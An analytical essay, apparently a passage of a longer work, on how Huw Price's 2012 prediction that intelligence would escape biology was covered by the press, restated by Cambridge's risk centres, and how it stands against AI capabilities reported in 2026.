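Anders Sandberg, one of the Oxford researchers whose work on brain emulation Price and Tallinn had cited, offered an explanation at the time in *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. The "silliness heuristic" is the habit of judging from the surface of a message whether it is worth any thought. An idea can seem silly because it sounds absurd, would make no practical difference, would be embarrassing to take seriously, or is politically unacceptable. The habit saves time with familiar subjects, but Sandberg thought it unreliable for dangers that nobody has experienced. Silliness also spreads by association, so a serious idea starts to look silly next to a picture of a red-eyed robot.

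He argued that the robot appears in the coverage because a staid old university contemplating wild threats makes a good story, and because editors illustrate stories with images that everyone knows. Then the media copy one another, with more distortion at each step, and the next journalist learns about the subject from the result. The November coverage supports his point about copying. Tom's Hardware's *UK University Warns Computers Could Take Over The World* repeats a quotation that TechRadar had spliced together from two sources, along with TechRadar's misspelling "Universtiy". Complex presented remarks from the university's release as an interview that Price had given to *The Register*.

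Sandberg offered no evidence that the pictures made anyone dismiss the research, so that part of his case is only plausible. He also thought that the public and funding bodies would ignore researchers who described their work as "reducing the risk of intelligence excursions", and that researchers who played down whatever sounded radical would avoid the most important questions. He preferred to lead people slowly from one sensible claim to the next, though he admitted that this might take a lifetime and would never fit into a sound bite.

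The technology journalist Wendy Grossman offered a different explanation in *Robot wars*, her net.wars column for 30 November 2012. She suggested that people and other animals instinctively think anything that moves by itself is more intelligent than anything that stays put. A Roomba robot vacuum cleaner therefore seems cleverer than a modern dishwasher, though she thought it wasn't. Her suggestion is a guess, but it would explain why newspapers illustrated a story about software with a walking metal skeleton.

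Grossman was glad that the founders were thinking about existential risk. She had just taken part in a Voice of Russia radio discussion, where nearly everyone agreed that the evidence was too thin to put a date on dangerous machine intelligence. The programme still focused on killer robots rather than synthetic biology, which she considered a much more immediate danger. She also worried about real killer machines. The week before, Human Rights Watch had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, saying they could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Grossman added that keeping a person in charge might not help much, because an operator with seconds to decide will usually accept the machine's suggestion.

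### The publicity the founders wanted

The founders had sought the attention. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who later ran CSER, was then a project manager at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had no official role at CSER but was in touch with those who did. In a comment under betterthanwell's post, he wrote that the coverage came from a "deliberate and well-orchestrated 'media splash' campaign". He thought the *Sunday Times* article unfortunate and stressed that its more controversial statements were the journalist's own. On balance he was pleased, because "even the term getting out there is a positive". Betterthanwell guessed that the number of people who had heard of existential risk had doubled several times that day.

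In the thread, Betterthanwell thought the humanoid killer robot of the Terminator films "worse than useless" as a picture of the danger, but found their other scenario, in which Skynet launches the world's nuclear weapons, "not completely far-fetched". Another member said that his conversations about the subject tended to start with the Terminator and move on through drones and Skynet to general AI, with people dropping out wherever they felt comfortable.

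Rees was cheerful about the coverage too. WNYC Studios, the American public radio station, introduced an interview with him with a clip from *The Terminator*. He said he had been "amazed at the generally positive response" to a big article in a British newspaper, and joked that pictures of robots had given the press "all the ingredients of a good story". The presenter, Brooke Gladstone, admitted that the amount of coverage depends on how much mayhem is possible and hardly at all on how likely it is. Rees replied that this was a reason for academics to work out which risks deserve attention, since the ones that appeal most to journalists "may be the least probable".

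He may have had the robots in mind. When Gladstone asked which existential risk he thought least likely, he said he hoped the probability of a runaway computer catastrophe was zero, but that he didn't know. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, Rees worried most about biological dangers, while Price and Tallinn were very concerned about AI. The press had therefore focused on a danger that one of the centre's three founders hoped was not real.

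Rees was not a neutral judge of how his own project was received, and some of the coverage was mocking. Maclean's titled its article *Three technophobes join forces to battle the rise of the machines*, although the group included a founder of Skype. Price had expected ridicule. He said in the release that if there were significant risks, it would be "an additional danger" for them to stay outside serious research just because they sounded like science fiction. He told Hebden in 2015 that CSER had deliberately filled its advisory board with "extremely well-respected" people, including Stephen Hawking, to counter any impression of flakiness.

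## How Price and Cambridge reused the idea, and how the prediction stands in 2026

After the headlines of November 2012, Price and the two Cambridge centres he helped set up kept using the idea but changed its date and, to some extent, what it predicted. CSER's website still has the release wording, including "this century or next", in an article that credits the remark to Price. In his January 2013 essay, Price wrote that people were "nearing" the escape and gave no date.

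The next version of the idea came with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). The University of Cambridge (2015) announced the centre on 3 December 2015, with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust. The university's unsigned press release makes up most of CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015). The university quoted Price, the new centre's director, but not on when intelligence might escape biology.

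In April 2016 Price sent his evidence to Parliament in a personal capacity. He wrote *We need the best of human intelligence* (Price, 2016) as academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). He had first published that essay in the magazine *Aeon*, and CFI's profile of him repeats the essay's sentence about timing. About a year later he explained the prediction to Sergay in the interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation.

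| Text | Whose words | Event | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| University release, November 2012, and CSER's website | Price, quoted | Intelligence "escapes the constraints of biology" | "this century or next" |
| *New York Times* essay, January 2013 | Price | The same escape | People are "nearing" it |
| University of Cambridge, announcing CFI, December 2015 | Unsigned | Human-level AI, which might then go further | "within this century", according to "some researchers" |
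| Price, evidence to Parliament, April 2016 | Price | AGI | More likely than not "well within this century", according to a survey |
| Price, *Aeon* essay, 2016 | Price | Human-level intelligence in machines | More likely than not within this century, according to most specialists |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation interview, about 2017 | Price | Machines as smart as people "in many dimensions" | No date of his own |

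The stated window shrank from 188 years to 85. Price never said he had changed his mind, and he may not have, since anyone who thinks human-level AI will probably arrive by 2100 must also think it will probably arrive by 2200. But the 2012 prediction was his own judgement, while by 2016 he was reporting AI researchers' estimates.

The claimed number of those researchers also seemed to grow. In December 2015 the university referred only to "some researchers". In April 2016 Price cited a survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which he said most respondents expected AGI this century. In *Aeon* he wrote of "most artificial intelligence (AI) specialists" and didn't mention a survey. He had been more careful in his evidence to Parliament, where he warned that the date might depend on an unknown number of conceptual advances. He also said there that AGI might be only "decades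 away", a phrase he took from a researcher who had meant to reassure people that it wasn't imminent.

The predicted event also changed from the single escape Price had spoken of in 2012 to two stages. In the CFI announcement and the *Aeon* essay, machines first reach the human level and then, "freed of biological constraints", might become much more intelligent, with no date given. This removes the doubt about how intelligent the machines in the original remark had to be. Price again used the birth canal as his example of a constraint, but he now gave the brain's power as 20 watts, or about 410 calories a day, less than half his 2013 figure.

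He ended the essay by saying that "our grandchildren, or their grandchildren" would probably live in an era more "Machinocene than Anthropocene", one shaped more by machines than by people. Some of that later generation will be alive after 2100, so he still allowed two centuries for the wider transformation.

In 2016 Price also gave the prediction some of the positive support that his 2013 essay lacked. He told Parliament that nobody knew how long the path to high-level machine intelligence was, but that companies and governments would keep going because every step along it would be worth a great deal to them. This is a good reason to expect sustained effort, but it doesn't show that the effort will succeed.

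Price was less convincing when he wrote that AI, then worth "trillions of dollars", was well on the way to a "mega-Keynes". I. J. Good had jokingly valued an ultra-intelligent machine at a million times the economist John Maynard Keynes, whom someone had valued at £100 billion. A mega-Keynes is therefore £100,000 trillion, of which trillions of dollars is a tiny fraction.

Price gave the prediction its most modest form in his interview with Sergay, saying that people would share the planet with a lot of non-biological "stuff". He thought this claim had become much less controversial since he first wrote it. He said most people in the field expected AGI, but we might get many specialist machines instead, each good at part of what people do. Sergay had misquoted the timing as "sometime in the next century", which could mean the next hundred years or the 2100s, and Price didn't correct him.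 Ó hÉigeartaigh, who agreed with the prediction "in principle", told Sergay that hardly anyone expected true general AI in less than 20 years.

### Who has to take the risk seriously

In June 2023, after Price had retired from his Cambridge chair and left his post at CFI, *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price and Matthew Connolly posted a reply in August, and in October Price rewrote it alone as *Big Bang, Low Bar*. The title is a slogan for the safety rule that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

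Price used the rule to argue about who is responsible for weighing warnings. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers warned that seals in its booster rockets could fail in the cold, and managers overruled them. At least everyone knew whose job it was to weigh that warning. Price argued that no institution has that job for AI yet, so for now it falls on everyone who can influence the discussion, including scientific journals. He accused *Nature* of dismissing the fears of leading AI researchers without comparable expertise to set against them.

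He also drew on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who holds that people are responsible for considering the consequences of being wrong. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to miss as few heart attacks as possible, while criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free to avoid convicting an innocent one. Price thought wrongly dismissing an existential risk would be so harmful that those who want to dismiss it should have to prove much more than those who want to study it.

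To gauge how low the risk from AI should be, he looked at commercial aviation, which had about three serious accidents a year among 100,000 flights a day. He rounded this to one in 10 million flights and called it a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI. He had earlier guessed, when Sergay asked him, that the risk from AI this century was between zero and 10%, and the top of that range is a million times higher than the aviation figure. The comparison is loose because it sets the risk of one flight against the risk over a whole century, but nobody can show that the risk from AI is anywhere near as low as one in 10 million.

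A bar that low would let in almost any disaster that people can't rule out. Price sensibly relied on expert opinion to exclude the far-fetched ones, though he admitted there were major figures on both sides. Like his 2013 seat-belt comparison, the rule justifies precautions but doesn't support his 2012 prediction. His only comment on timing was that AGI "is not launching tomorrow". Searches turn up no statement he made between 2024 and 2026 about the prediction, so it is unclear whether he thinks it has come true.

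### Doing much of what brains do

Whether the prediction has come true depends on what "escapes" means. In the least demanding sense it has, because machines now do much of what brains do while working under different physical limits. In 2015 Zoubin Ghahramani, CFI's deputy director, said in the University of Cambridge announcement that machines had "near-human abilities at many cognitive tasks", such as translating and recognising images. The achievements of machines in 2026 are much harder to attribute to narrow skill.

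On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture sets a tight limit on how much the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it and confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

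A person writing one line a minute, eight hours a day, would need 97 years to produce that much code. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". The example shows what a mind can do when it isn't limited by a human lifespan or memory.

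The evaluation group METR has measured progress more systematically. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report models' "time horizons" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

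This sense of "escapes" is close to the one Price gave Sergay, in which machines are as smart as people "in many dimensions". In that sense, his prediction came true within about 14 of the 188 years it allowed. This was also the easiest version of the prediction to fulfil, because "much" and "many" set no exact standard.

### Matching people across the board

AGI is a stricter standard, and current models still fail at some things that people can do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two failures in METR's tests. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In 2013, Price had been willing to suppose that computers would never write philosophy.

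Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their tests, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research and wrote papers on it, which expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected. Training methods help to explain the gap. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and receives a reward for those that succeed. This works well in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. It is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, which may take years to prove good or bad.

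Even on more ordinary work, the benchmark figures may overstate what AI can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts extrapolated from METR's measurements with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This casts more doubt on the extrapolations than on METR's measurements, and Naam still calls the real capabilities impressive. But it is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon on test tasks can do any 27-hour job.

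Other evidence suggests the remaining gap could close quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. This is an early form of the feedback Good predicted, though people still take part in it.

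Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also doesn't contradict the rejected papers, since AI can speed up research a great deal by writing code and running experiments while people choose what to investigate.

Machines have therefore partly met this standard. How close they come depends on which people they have to match. Most people couldn't design a useful AI evaluation or write a publishable research paper either, so these failures matter more when machines are compared with the best specialists than with ordinary people.

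### What still ties the machines to people

AI systems depend on people for their training data, chips, electricity and, to a large extent, direction. Today's models first learn from text that people wrote, which complicates Price and Tallinn's argument from evolution that machines would be indifferent to human concerns. Such a model has at least learned from a record of those concerns, though it may not act on them. Reinforcement learning reduces the need for human data, but mainly in fields where a program can check the answers.

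People also make the chips and run the power stations. These are real limits, but not the biological ones that Price meant. Depending on others doesn't make something less intelligent, just as a child isn't less intelligent for learning from other people's words and eating their food.

It is harder to assess who directed the work, and headlines about the Riemann hypothesis differed on who deserved credit. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) credited the machine, Williams's title credited the mathematician, and The Innovation Insights' *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026) credited both. Alpöge's own account best fits shared credit. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he began the search in a simpler setting, then moved it to one where he hoped to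 combine two ideas. He credited Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. Claude did work that no person had managed in 167 years, but a person chose the problem and guided the search.

### Controlling the environment

In 2013, Price's test was whether machines control their environment better than people do. They don't. People decide which models to build, how much computing power to give them and what to use them for. Anthropic also decided how much to publish about the speed of its own research.

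Kapoor and colleagues argue that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. For example, AI may find new drugs faster, but they still have to go through years of clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, to treating AI as "akin to a separate species". If they are right, Price's comparison between people and gorillas is misleading, because machines are not a rival group with an environment of their own to defend.

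However, people can give up control without a rival taking it. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Sergay that an off switch becomes hard to use once a system runs a country's infrastructure or health care, just as nobody wants to switch off an autopilot mid-flight without being sure it is safe. The system's owners would still formally be in charge. Price's test leaves unclear how much control people would have to hand over before the machines counted as being in control.
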